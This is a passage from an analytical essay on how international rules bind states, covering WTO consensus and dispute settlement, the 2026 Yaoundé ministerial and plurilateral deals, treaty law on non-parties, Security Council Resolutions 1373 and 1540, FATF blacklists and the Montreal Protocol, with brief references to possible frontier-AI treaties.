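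Still, the timing fits Steinberg's pattern. The United States and the EU needed every member's consent to launch a round at Doha, and African ministers had refused theirs in Seattle two years earlier. The declaration also explained TRIPS without changing its text, and it left a practical problem unsolved. A country without a pharmaceutical industry gains little from a licence to manufacture, and TRIPS restricted exports from countries that could manufacture for it. In 2003 members agreed on a waiver to permit such exports, and in 2005 they adopted an amendment to make the waiver permanent. The amendment took effect only in 2017. Rwanda was the first country to import medicine under the waiver, HIV drugs from Canada, and for many years it was the only one.

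Amendments bind only the members that accept them, so the text of TRIPS now differs between neighbouring countries. *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?* (Trade β Blog, 2023) notes that in 2023 the amended version applied in Côte d'Ivoire but not in Ghana, which had not ratified it. Ghana lost little because it could still rely on the waiver. But countries had to accept TRIPS to join the WTO, while the improved text applies to a member only if its parliament makes time to ratify it.

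### Terms for late joiners

GATT members that had not accepted the WTO Agreement when it took effect in 1995 had two more years to join as founding members. Waiting did not give them longer to meet phased obligations, because Article XIV:2 required them to follow the original timetable.

A government that was not an original member can join under Article XII "on terms to be agreed between it and the WTO". It has to accept the existing multilateral agreements, so the negotiation is about what further commitments it will make. Any member can join the working party that examines the applicant's laws, and any member can ask it for lower tariffs. The applicant can ask only for admission. Under the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule, it must extend any concession it makes to one member to all of them. Two thirds of the members can approve the terms, but in practice they look for consensus, which allows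 a single government to hold up an application. Georgia delayed Russia's until 2011, when the two countries agreed on monitoring trade across their disputed border. An existing member can also let the newcomer in but decline to apply the WTO agreements to it, if it gives notice before the terms are approved.

China negotiated for 15 years before it joined the WTO in 2001. It accepted conditions that no founding member had, including a rule that for 12 years let other members restrict import surges from China alone. After joining, though, it had the same veto as every other member. Goldstein and Sykes note that new rules on state-led industry, which the United States has wanted for years, would need the agreement of China and its political allies.

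### Panels and retaliation

Under GATT, a government facing a complaint could block the appointment of a panel, the adoption of the panel's report, and any permission to retaliate. Goldstein and Sykes estimate that members still adopted about three quarters of the reports. Members authorised retaliation only once.

The WTO reversed this with *negative consensus*, under which a step goes ahead unless every member present agrees to stop it, which the complaining government will not do. A dispute now begins with consultations. If they fail, the complainant asks the Dispute Settlement Body, in which all members sit, for a panel. The accused government can block the first request but not the second. For example, TPM Consultants' *October 2026* (2026) records that Russia obtained a panel on the EU's carbon border levy in September 2026, at its second attempt. The panel, usually of three experts,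 decides whether the measure breaks the rules, and either side may appeal.

A government that loses a dispute has a reasonable period to change its measure. If it does not, the winner can ask for permission to suspend some of its own obligations, normally by raising tariffs on the loser's goods, and an arbitrator can limit the amount to the trade the winner is losing. The EU obtained such permission against the United States in a case about olives, according to SUFE's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*. *Not So Member-Driven After All* (Vidigal 2025) traces this system to GATT officials of the 1950s and 1960s and stresses that the loser has to end the violation but owes nothing for the harm its measure did during the case.

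Retaliation works well for an economy whose market other countries need. In 2003 the United States dropped its steel tariffs after the EU prepared to retaliate with duties on more than $2 billion of American goods. The same right is almost useless to a small country, because its market is too small to matter to foreign exporters and higher tariffs make imports more expensive for its own people.

Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 inhabitants, won a WTO case against American restrictions on online gambling. It asked for the right to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, and in 2007 the arbitrators allowed $21 million. Because tariffs on American goods would have hurt Antigua itself, they let it suspend its protection of American intellectual property instead. TRIPS, which few small countries had wanted, required that protection, so Antigua could retaliate by withholding it. Antigua announced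 plans to do so but did not carry them out, and the two countries did not reach a settlement that satisfied Antigua. Ecuador won a similar right against the European Community over bananas in 2000, worth $201.6 million a year, and never used it either.

### The empty Appellate Body

Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which should have seven judges, three of whom hear each case. WTO members appoint the judges by consensus, so the veto that protects members outside the room also let the United States block appointments. It did so repeatedly until, on 11 December 2019, too few judges remained to hear a case.

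WTO panels still hear disputes, but members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending. The Appellate Body has no judges, so an appeal stays pending indefinitely. Diplomats call this an "appeal into the void". It gives the losing side much of the blocking power it had under GATT. By September 2026 there had been 25 such appeals, four of them in the previous year, according to the director of the WTO's legal affairs division in Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

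Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, reported that in February 2026 the United States appealed a ruling against tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act at the same meeting at which it again blocked the appointment of judges. Developing countries have also appealed to the non-functioning body, as Indonesia did in 2022 after losing a case about its ban on exporting nickel ore. Because the appeal cannot be heard, it protects a small country that loses a case from having to comply with the ruling.

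Washington complains that the judges invented obligations that members had never negotiated. Goldstein and Sykes largely agree, citing rulings on whether Chinese state-owned firms count as public bodies when they subsidise others, and on an American method of calculating anti-dumping duties, an issue US negotiators believed they had kept out of the treaty. They think that GATT's loopholes kept powerful countries in the system, and that the United States has in effect withdrawn from the WTO without formally leaving. Howse (2026) disputes the widespread view that American tariffs may destroy the WTO, and argues that it can survive and adapt.

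Members still use the WTO's dispute system even though its Appellate Body is paralysed. They had brought 55 new cases since the paralysis began, as of October 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), and many losing parties choose not to appeal. Since 2020, a group including the EU, China and Brazil has also run a substitute in which arbitrators hear appeals between participants. The United States has not joined, so a country with a complaint against it cannot use this arrangement.

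The latest attempt to refill the Appellate Body failed on 24 November 2026. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), Colombia presented the proposal for the 102nd time, now on behalf of 132 members, and the United States again refused, citing 56 examples of overreach it had listed in October.

At the same meeting, Brazil asked for a panel on new duties of 25% and 12.5% that the United States had imposed after Section 301 investigations. The United States objected, which it can do only once, so Brazil can have its panel if it asks again. But if Brazil wins, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. Brazil is still bound by TRIPS, which it accepted partly in return for neutral rulings that were supposed to replace Section 301.

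## When one member refuses: the 2026 WTO conference and agreements among the willing

The WTO's consensus rule lets any member block a decision. The United States has used it against the Appellate Body, and India used it in March 2026 at the Ministerial Conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. There, 129 of the WTO's 166 members asked to add an agreement on investment to the WTO's rulebook, but India refused, which kept the agreement out. Members also failed to renew a 1998 ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions. Meanwhile, 66 members announced that they would bring an e-commerce agreement into force among themselves.

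Both agreements grew out of *joint statement initiatives*. At the 2017 conference in Buenos Aires, groups of members issued joint statements announcing talks on a subject, although the full membership had given them no mandate. About 70 members backed each of the two initiatives at the start, and any other member could join. These groups were much larger than a Green Room and, unlike a Green Room, were writing texts that would bind only the participants. Such a text is called a *plurilateral agreement*.

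### India's refusal in Yaoundé

The Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement provides for governments to publish their rules for foreign investors, simplify their procedures and cooperate with one another. It does not open markets, protect investments or let investors sue governments, as Karl Sauvant and Rajesh Aggarwal pointed out in *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation* (SMN News). Developing countries need not apply a provision until they have the capacity.

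Supporters first tried to add the investment agreement to the WTO rulebook at the 2024 conference in Abu Dhabi, where India kept the request off the agenda. Comont (2026), in *Are We One Step Away from a Ministerial Decision*, counted eleven later General Council discussions, and India, Türkiye and South Africa were opposed each time. South Africa dropped its objection in December 2025. Türkiye's minister withdrew his country's objection at the opening session in Yaoundé, according to IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*. Third World Network reported that Cameroon and Mozambique, which spoke for the African Group, pleaded with India to let the agreement through. India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, wrote afterwards that India had shown "the courage to stand alone", as quoted in Business Standard's *India opposes China-led investment pact's inclusion in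 WTO framework* (2026).

In 1994 dozens of governments accepted a package they disliked because they risked losing access to the United States and European Community markets if they refused. The investment agreement's supporters could not threaten India in this way, because the agreement grants no market access to withhold. India can also simplify its own investment procedures without joining. Its refusal brought diplomatic pressure, which a government can withstand for a long time. During a review of India's trade policy that summer, Gambia and Costa Rica asked it to drop its objection and Canada criticised its stance, according to The Indian Express' *India sets terms to advance talks on WTO plurilateral deal* (2026).

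### How the ban on digital duties lapsed

In 1998 WTO members promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software or films that a customer downloads from abroad, but they never settled exactly what the phrase covers. They made the promise temporary, so renewing it required a new consensus every few years. A single member could therefore end it by blocking renewal, which would not be possible with a permanent rule.

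In Yaoundé the United States wanted to make the ban permanent. Several developing countries refused because they wanted to keep their policy options open, and a compromise draft listed extensions of four to six years. Bruegel's *EU policy on the World Trade Organization* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to a dispute between the United States and Brazil. The United States would accept a work plan for WTO reform only if the ban continued for more than two years. Brazil refused, probably because it was frustrated over the stalled farm talks. India, the holdout on investment, appeared ready to accept a four-year extension. Anonymous participants quoted in Kanth's *MC14 ends with no outcomes on key issues* (2026) blamed the United States for linking everything to the ban.

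Some developing countries also linked two subjects: they wanted the suspension of one type of TRIPS complaint to last as long as the ban on duties. Members had suspended complaints against governments that have broken no rule but have deprived another member of a benefit it expected. Ministers renewed neither the suspension nor the ban, and the reform plan went back to Geneva unadopted. Linking subjects had helped to close the Uruguay Round, but in Yaoundé no government stood to lose market access by refusing, and the links meant that one disagreement held up everything else.

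The ban lapsed on 30 March, according to *MC14 in Yaoundé* (Junio, 2026). Governments may now charge such duties but are not required to. A group of members has kept the ban among themselves since 8 May (*General Council chair outlines next steps to build on momentum from MC14*, 2026). The full membership had still not restored it in October, when McLoone (2026) reported on the latest attempt in *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

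### The e-commerce group goes ahead

In February and December 2025, the e-commerce group asked the General Council to add its agreement to the rulebook, but failed both times. On 28 March 2026, the participants announced in the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) that they would apply the agreement among themselves while they continued to seek consensus.

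Published counts of the group differ depending on how they treat the EU. The declaration lists 40 participants, including the EU. Replacing the EU with its 27 member states gives 66, and counting the EU as well, since it is also a WTO member, gives 67. According to the conveners, the group accounts for about 70% of world trade. The United States, India, Brazil and Indonesia are not on the list. The United States pushed in Yaoundé for a permanent ban on digital duties but stayed out of this agreement, which bans them among its parties.

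Besides banning those duties, the agreement requires its parties to recognise electronic signatures and contracts and to protect online customers from fraud. It takes effect once 45 members have accepted it. An acceptance by the EU counts as 27, so the EU and 18 others would be enough. In July the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion of the Agreement* (2026) started the EU's procedure, which also needs the European Parliament's consent. The group is aiming for mid-2027, according to the WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*.

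A country that joins the agreement late gets easier terms than one applying to the WTO. Any WTO member can become a party by depositing its acceptance, without negotiating terms of entry. It cannot make reservations unless the other parties consent, and an existing party may decline to apply the agreement to it. Members that do not join can attend the agreement's committee as observers.

The parties have also provided for appeals without the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members. Panels will hear their disputes under a copy of the WTO procedure, and any appeal must go to arbitrators, who have 90 days to decide. A party therefore cannot block a panel's ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case.

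The group still relies on the WTO's staff, and other members object to that. The agreement makes the Director-General its depositary, the official who receives and records acceptances, and requires the Secretariat to service it. India asked in July what authority either had to do this without the consent of all members. Kanth's *India confronts DG & ECA participants ahead of crucial GC meet* (2026) sets out India's argument that working for a subset of members amounts to taking instructions from an outside authority, which the WTO Agreement forbids. Pakistan did not object to the agreement's content but shared India's concern. The United States declared that the agreement "is not a WTO agreement", according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026).

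The Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, replied that international law allowed her to act as depositary and that no WTO rule prevented it. The EU (2026) agreed, and added that the agreement does not create obligations for other members or reduce their rights. In October the United States repeated its criticism and the EU defended her again, as Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026) reported. Her legal authority to act as depositary looks easier to defend than the use of staff time, since every member pays towards the Secretariat.

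### Four routes for a willing group

A group of members that wants new rules can take one of four routes, which differ mostly in how much of the benefit the group can keep for itself and in what other members can do to block the group.

| Route | Whom it binds | Who benefits | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurilateral agreement in Annex 4 of the WTO Agreement | Members that accept it | The parties, and others only if the parties choose | Any WTO member |
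| Critical-mass agreement | Participants | All WTO members | No outsider formally, but a large trader can sink it by staying out |
| Changes to members' own schedules | Each member that changes its schedule | All WTO members | Members that object when the changes come up for review |
| Agreement outside the WTO | Parties | The parties, and others where WTO rules require equal treatment | Nobody outside the group |

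Annex 4 of the rulebook is reserved for plurilateral agreements. The main one covers government procurement. Its parties open public contracts to one another's companies and may keep them closed to everyone else's. Under Article X:9, members can add an agreement "exclusively by consensus", and they have not added a new one since 1995. Because an Annex 4 agreement can exclude outsiders from its benefits, it makes some sense for outsiders to have a say in adding it. That reasoning hardly applies to the investment agreement, whose benefits, the EU argues, will reach all members whether they join or not.

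Members that take the *critical-mass* route share the benefits of their agreement with the whole WTO. The model is the Information Technology Agreement, which a group of members announced at the Singapore conference in December 1996. They promised to abolish their tariffs on computers, telecommunications equipment, semiconductors and similar products by 2000. Under the most-favoured-nation rule, exporters from every WTO member got the same duty-free treatment, even if their own country kept its tariffs.

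Participants could accept some free riding, but not by a major producer, so they agreed that the deal would take effect only if countries accounting for about 90% of world trade in these products joined by April 1997. The signatories in Singapore fell short of that share, but more governments joined over the winter, and the agreement went ahead without needing a consensus of the full membership. This approach works best for products that a few countries dominate, because a handful of signatures then covers most of the trade.

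Participants in the Information Technology Agreement carried it out by changing their *schedules*, the lists in which each member records its tariff ceilings and its commitments on services. A group can also do this without setting a threshold. In 2021, 67 members finished another joint statement initiative, on licensing procedures for service companies, and wrote the new rules into their services schedules. Foreign firms benefit even if their own government does not take part. But other members may object while such changes are under review. India and South Africa did, and lifted their objections only at the Abu Dhabi conference in 2024. This route works only for promises that a member can make for itself, so it cannot create a committee or a new appeals procedure.

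States can make an agreement outside the WTO without anyone else's permission. The e-commerce agreement is now legally outside the WTO, although it uses WTO staff. Its parties are still bound by their WTO obligations. If one of them began charging duties only on downloads from non-parties, a non-party might complain of unequal treatment. The outcome would be hard to predict because WTO members have never agreed whether a download counts as a good or a service.

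### India's case and its critics

India's main legal objection is that members never agreed to negotiate on investment at the WTO, so a group of them cannot create a mandate by announcing one. In a policy brief from an Indian research institute, Shaikh, Vashisht and Aggarwal also worry that admitting the resulting agreement would weaken decision-making by consensus.

The political objection is about who writes the rules. The Global Trade Research Initiative, a Delhi think tank, told Nandi in *India backs investment facilitation objectives; says WTO not right forum* that such deals could push the issue of farm subsidies aside and create a two-tier WTO dominated by the major economies. When everything has to pass together, a country that wants changes in farm trade can withhold its consent on digital trade or investment. If other countries can get what they want in separate groups, they have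 less reason to offer anything on agriculture.

An open invitation is also less useful to a government that lacks the staff to take part. In October several small delegations complained that they could not keep up even with the meetings on WTO reform.

Critics answer that one government is deciding for 129 others, many of them poorer than India. By September there were 131 supporters, including 94 developing economies, 29 of which were least developed countries, according to Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026). That makes it hard to describe the group as a rich countries' club, though China led the initiative and many smaller supporters may simply want Chinese investment. India can protect itself by not signing. In India, Business Standard's *India must rethink its trade stance as WTO struggles for relevance* also found it "hard to see why" the country objected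 to reforms it needs anyway.

Developing countries are divided, sometimes within one group. The ACP group says nothing positive about plurilateral agreements in general, yet two thirds of its members are in the investment agreement (Trade β Blog, *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up*, 2026).

India's fear of setting a precedent seems better founded politically than legally. Article X:9 requires a separate consensus for every agreement, so India could accept this one and still block the next, though it would then find it harder to argue that such groups have no mandate. The argument that the veto gives India bargaining power is stronger, but the veto hasn't produced results on agriculture so far. It has also led the e-commerce group to proceed without India's consent, and India can observe an agreement made that way but cannot stop it.

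India may have drawn a similar conclusion. On 16 September 2026, days after a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies had called for "appropriate pathways" for plurilateral initiatives, India circulated principles for admitting them. Under these principles, an initiative should not harm the rights of members that stay out or draw money and staff away from development work, and special treatment for poorer countries should be central. India left the safeguards themselves for later negotiation, and experts disagree about whether it has softened its position or is trying to look more conciliatory.

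India submitted the paper to the wider talks on WTO reform, while the EU wants a decision on the investment agreement without waiting for those talks. On 30 November, Okonjo-Iweala reported that no negotiating area had returned to substantive negotiations (WTO, *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial*, 2026). Ministers next meet in 2028. If the e-commerce group keeps to its timetable, its agreement will have been in force for months by then.

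## How rules reach states that never joined

India will have no obligations under the e-commerce agreement when it takes effect, because India did not accept it. WTO members left out of a Green Room meeting can be bound by the outcome only because they accepted the founding treaty years earlier. States that have accepted no such treaty are much harder to bind. Governments have tried to do so through customary law, through the United Nations Security Council and, probably with the most success, by putting states that stay out at an economic disadvantage.

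### What a treaty can do to a non-party

The United Nations' Vienna Convention has five short articles on non-parties. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for non-parties without their consent. Under Article 35, a treaty provision imposes an obligation on a non-party only if the parties intend it to and the non-party expressly accepts the obligation in writing. Rights are easier to create, because Article 36 presumes that a non-party agrees to a right the parties intend to grant it unless it indicates otherwise.

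If A, B and C, from the ten-state example, put their AI testing rule into a treaty and write that all ten states must follow it, J is not bound. If J's government then accepts the clause on hospital models in writing, J must follow that clause but is not bound by the rest of the treaty. Schweisfurth (1985), in *International Treaties and Third States*, describes this as a "collateral agreement" between the outsider and the parties, and J's obligation comes from that agreement rather than from the treaty. Under Article 37, changing or cancelling the obligation normally requires the consent of both J and the parties.

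These articles protect an outsider's legal position, but a treaty can hurt its interests without changing that position, as when rivals form a military alliance or two trading partners cut tariffs for each other. According to Schweisfurth, the outsider can protest politically but has no legal means of stopping such a treaty. For example, the International Coffee Agreement of 1983 required its members to limit the coffee they bought from non-members whenever export quotas were in force. Non-members lost sales, but the agreement placed no duty on them. Governments later used the same distinction to press outsiders over refrigerants and nuclear fuel.

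At the conference that drew up the Vienna Convention, Eastern states wanted every state to have a right to join treaties of general interest. Much of the dispute was about divided countries such as Germany, Korea and Vietnam, and the conference adopted only a declaration without legal force. One Soviet jurist went further and argued that a treaty concluded without the most directly interested state was void. Schweisfurth replied that any government can call itself directly interested, the great powers most easily, so such a right would end states' freedom to choose their treaty partners. He accepted one exception, that a treaty on how to run a particular territory must include the state that governs it, so other states cannot set up a regime for the Panama Canal without Panama.

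### When a treaty rule becomes custom

Customary law grows out of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, and it needs no signature. Under Article 38, a treaty rule may bind a non-party as a customary rule "recognized as such", but the article does not specify who has to recognise it. On a broad reading, recognition by a large number of states is enough to bind everybody, while on a strict reading each outsider has to recognise the rule for itself. Schweisfurth thinks the wording allows both readings but prefers the strict one, because the broad one would let a group of states do through custom what Article 34 forbids them to do by treaty.

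In 1969 the International Court of Justice ruled on a dispute over the North Sea seabed. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed by a method from a 1958 convention that West Germany had signed but never ratified. They argued that the method had become custom and so bound West Germany anyway. The court accepted that a treaty rule could become custom, even quite quickly, if many states took part in the treaty, including those with a special interest in the rule. It found that this had not happened, and West Germany won.

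Even on the reading that favours it, custom is a hard way to bind states that never joined. It requires consistent practice by many governments, and there is very little on AI so far. A state can also exempt itself from a new customary rule by objecting persistently while the rule is forming. But a court might treat the few governments with frontier developers on their territory as specially interested states and give them extra weight.

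### Regimes valid for everyone

Some lawyers believe that certain treaties, which they call "objective regimes", bind all states from the start because of what they regulate. The usual examples are treaties that demilitarise a territory or open a canal or an international river to shipping. A canal would be hard to run if every passing ship could dispute the rules because its government had never signed the treaty.

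The idea of objective regimes has weak support in law. The International Law Commission declined to treat them as a special category when it prepared the Vienna Convention, and the conference that adopted the convention took the same approach. Schweisfurth cites the scholar Philippe Cahier, who found only two cases in which the idea had come up in practice. One concerned the Åland Islands in the Baltic, which an 1856 treaty had demilitarised, and the other concerned Namibia. Cahier thought that ordinary rules could explain both.

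Eckart Klein studied such treaties and concluded that none of them bound outsiders by its own force. Outside states were bound because the rules had become custom or because those states had gone along with the regime, for instance by recognising it or failing to protest. This seems right, but going along with a regime is a rather weak form of consent. A state that says nothing about a canal treaty for thirty years is in much the same position as a WTO delegation that says nothing on the last night of a conference.

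A related claim is that a treaty binds every state if the stakes are high enough. Some Soviet authors argued this about the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose purpose outsiders could defeat by ignoring it. Schweisfurth thought this was a good reason to want every state to join, but not a reason why a state that had not joined was bound. The same reply would apply to a treaty on frontier AI, however dangerous the models.

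### Resolution 1373

The Security Council can bind nearly every state without seeking its consent again, because members of the United Nations agree under Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. In the ten-state example, D accepted later decisions in much the same way when it joined its organisation, but D could still object at the full meeting, whereas a United Nations member without a Council seat has no vote on the Council's decisions. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold five of the 15 seats permanently, and each can veto a decision. The General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms.

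For most of its history, the Council used this power in particular conflicts, for example to impose sanctions on one country. Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, dates the change to 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington. That day, all 15 members voted for a resolution on terrorism in general, which named no country and had no end date (UN News, *Security Council unanimously adopts wide-ranging measures to combat terrorism*, 2001).

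The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373 (2001)* ordered all states to make it a crime to fund terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets without delay, deny terrorists safe haven and control borders effectively. It gave governments 90 days to report to a committee of all the Council's members. A 1999 treaty already covered terrorist financing, but only four states had ratified it by then. The resolution called on states to join that treaty, but it also made much of the treaty's content compulsory for all states, whether or not they joined. It did not define terrorism, so each government could decide whom its new laws would cover.

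Costa Rica remarked that the Security Council had legislated for the first time with Resolution 1373, according to Talmon's *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005). Hinojosa-Martínez, in *A Critical Assessment of the Implementation of Security Council Resolution 1373*, thinks the emotional atmosphere after the September 11 attacks helps to explain why the Council took this step, which drew criticism from those who saw the Council as a purely executive body. Most states nevertheless accepted the resolution, according to Marschik. India had no seat on the Council in 2001, but the resolution did much to shape its debate on anti-terrorism legislation, according to *Anti-Terrorism Resolutions*, an article critical of the Council's role.

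### How five governments drafted Resolution 1540

The Council legislated again in April 2004, this time against much more resistance. Resolution 1540 requires all states to pass laws and establish domestic controls to prevent the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, particularly for terrorist purposes (UN Press, 2004). Existing treaties dealt with governments and did not cover private smugglers or terrorist groups.

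President George W. Bush had called for such a resolution in September 2003. According to Arms Control Today's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD*, the United States spent almost three months drafting it and another three persuading the other four permanent members, while the ten elected members got one month. American officials wanted a vote before May, when the Council's presidency would pass to Pakistan, the member with the most doubts. In a news agency report carried by Dawn, a diplomat from one of the elected members said the five permanent members had written everything behind closed doors "with hardly any inputs from us".

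Six countries, including Canada, Mexico and South Africa, asked for an open debate, and more than a quarter of the organisation's members signed up to speak for four minutes each. The UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), the record of that debate, reads much like the complaints about the Green Room. "Those who are bound should be heard," said the Philippine delegate, whose country had a seat on the Council that year. He pointed out that a country with no such weapons would carry the same obligations as those that made them, and that most of the speakers were in the same position.

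Several governments doubted that the Council had the authority to legislate. Algeria noted that the Charter does not give it that mandate, but was willing to accept an exception because the threat was urgent. Peru wanted a treaty that countries could negotiate on an equal footing. India asked, "who will monitor the monitors?" and said it would not accept obligations from treaties it had not signed. Brazil was uneasy about ordering independent parliaments to pass particular laws.

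South Africa complained that the draft contained no list of controlled items, although many of the materials have ordinary uses in hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics. It also objected, as many others did, that the draft dealt at length with who must not get such weapons and very little with disarmament by those who had them.

Singapore made the best case for going ahead. It agreed that a treaty would be ideal, but said that negotiating one could take years and that a single attack could physically destroy a small, crowded country. New Zealand saw another advantage in the Council's ability to reach states that had deliberately stayed out of the main disarmament treaties, but it called the resolution a stopgap and warned that it would fail unless governments accepted it.

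The sponsors revised the draft three times. China had the word "interdiction" removed because it distrusted an American-led scheme for stopping suspicious ships. Germany got a mention of disarmament, though only in the preamble. Pakistan won assurances that the text applied only to future conduct, which mattered because the smuggling network of its nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan had just come to light. The sponsors also limited a passage on implementing arms control treaties to the countries that had joined them.

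Those three governments all had votes on the Council. Brazil, another elected member, had less success and regretted that the sponsors had taken up only a few of its proposals. India had no vote, but it benefited from the change made for Pakistan, since neither country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Consultation helped states outside the Council mainly when a voting member shared their objection.

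All 15 members voted in favour on 28 April, and the Philippines co-sponsored the text. After voting for it, Pakistan's ambassador said that the Council "cannot legislate for the world", according to the record of the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004). He added that the Council could hardly enforce disarmament against five members that had both nuclear weapons and vetoes.

### Reporting and complying

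Governments disagreed about how much of the resolution was binding. Pakistan counted five binding paragraphs, while the Acronym Institute, a disarmament organisation, counted three. Each state may decide which laws are "appropriate" and "effective". Germany's ambassador explained that punishing a state for failing to comply would require another Council decision, though an American official told Arms Control Today that the resolution was the toughest mandate the United Nations could give.

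By March 2026, 185 states had sent a first report on their measures and 157 had named an official as the contact for the resolution, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). The other eight UN member states had still sent nothing in August 2025, more than 20 years after the deadline, according to the chair of the UN 1540 Committee, and they have faced no penalty.

A state's report shows only that its government has answered the Council. According to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2025), the last full review, in 2022, found that laws had become stronger overall, but some states lacked the money, expertise or legal framework to carry out the resolution. These states did not openly refuse, so threatening them would achieve little. The committee tries to match these states with donors, but only six of its nine expert posts are filled.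 Russia wants the experts under strict control, and the United States complains that one Council member has kept them away from regional meetings.

Pakistan had hoped that a treaty would soon relieve the Council of its "exceptional responsibilities". The committee was originally set up for two years at most, but its current term runs until November 2032.

The UN Security Council has rarely imposed general rules on all states, as it did in Resolution 1540. Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, finds that the Council has largely avoided such resolutions in the past decade, having learned from the reaction to 1540, and argues that political changes have put any expansion of the practice out of reach. Any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, as Russia did in April 2024 with a draft on nuclear weapons in outer space. A binding resolution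 on AI could therefore pass only if neither the United States nor China vetoed it. If both agreed, governments without a seat on the Council could do very little to stop them.

### The Financial Action Task Force

In 1989 the G7, a group of large, rich economies, set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to combat money laundering. It began with 16 members and now has about 40. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, it began to combat terrorist financing too. Occidental College's *Blacklists Bankers and Bad Money* describes how the FATF publishes 40 recommendations and evaluates how well countries follow them. The recommendations are not a treaty and are not legally binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them, most through regional bodies modelled on the FATF.

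The Task Force puts pressure on governments by publishing lists. Assessors examine a country's laws and how its authorities apply them. If they find serious gaps, the country normally gets about a year to fix them. After that, the Task Force may place it on the "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring or, in the worst cases, on the "blacklist". Banks elsewhere then tend to examine payments to and from the country more closely. This costs them money, so some may charge more or drop customers there. The listed country's own banks and exporters then have a reason to press for new laws.

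Banks and investors may restrict a blacklisted country's access to money without any government ordering them to. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, calls this "market enforcement" and uses the Financial Action Task Force to demonstrate it. A list gives investors information about risk, and it works if they trust whoever compiles it and the listed countries are competing for capital.

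In the working paper *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) report results that, like some earlier findings, cast doubt on the idea that market pressure makes listed states comply. The effect of market pressure is hard to measure. Investors may already have been leaving a country with weak banks before it was listed, and a year's warning lets both investors and parliaments react early, so comparing the months before and after a listing could miss much of the effect.

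It seems clearer that governments respond to the lists than why they do. Between 2000 and 2001 the Task Force named 23 countries and territories as uncooperative, none of them members, and all 23 had left the list by 2006 after changing their rules. Perhaps their finance ministries expected losses that would not have happened, or wanted to avoid embarrassment. If so, the lists would still work, but only as long as governments expected a listing to harm them.

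In 2005 the Security Council strongly urged all states to follow the Task Force's recommendations. Since 2010 the Task Force has listed some of its own members, including Turkey and South Africa, as well as non-members. That makes the system fairer, although most of the countries it judges had no part in writing the original standards. The lists have had much less effect on North Korea and Iran, which have spent more than a decade on the blacklist. International sanctions had already cut off much of their foreign banking, so they had less to lose.

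### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The United States and the European Community, which together made most of the world's CFCs, dominated the negotiations. Twenty-four countries and the Community signed on the first day. The protocol needed at least 11 ratifications from countries that accounted for two thirds of world consumption before it could take effect, which it did in January 1989.

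The drafters worried that factories would move to countries that had not joined, so they required the parties to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties within a year. The parties later banned exporting the chemicals to non-parties and trading with non-parties in products that contained them, such as refrigerators. As with the coffee agreement, non-parties had no new duties, but a refrigerator maker in one of these countries stood to lose both its foreign supplies and its best markets. The parties could exempt a non-party that proved it was following the rules. Taiwan could not join because of its disputed status, so it followed the phase-out schedule as a non-party.

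The Montreal Protocol gave states other reasons to join besides its ban on trade with non-members. Developing countries that consumed little of the ozone-depleting chemicals got ten extra years to comply. China and India held out until the parties agreed in 1990 to set up a fund that would pay for the switch to other chemicals. The fund started with up to $240 million for three years, of which $80 million depended on those two joining. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, and the parties have since eliminated almost all the chemicals on the original list. The effects of the ban and the money are difficult to separate, and both would have achieved less if manufacturers had not found substitutes.

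The Montreal Protocol also has an unusual rule that can bind its parties to changes they voted against. Amendments normally bind only the parties that accept them, but the parties can "adjust" the deadlines for chemicals already on the list. They must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. The adjustment binds every party six months after formal notice, and no parliament has to ratify it.

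In practice the parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus. In 1990 they turned a planned 50% cut in the main CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. The power to vote may still have helped, since a government that knows it can be outvoted has less to gain by holding out. A party that objects can withdraw, but it would then face the ban on trade with non-parties.

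Adding new chemicals still takes an amendment that each state must ratify. A 2016 amendment covers HFCs, which replaced many CFCs but are powerful greenhouse gases. From 2033, it bans trade in HFCs with countries that have not accepted it.

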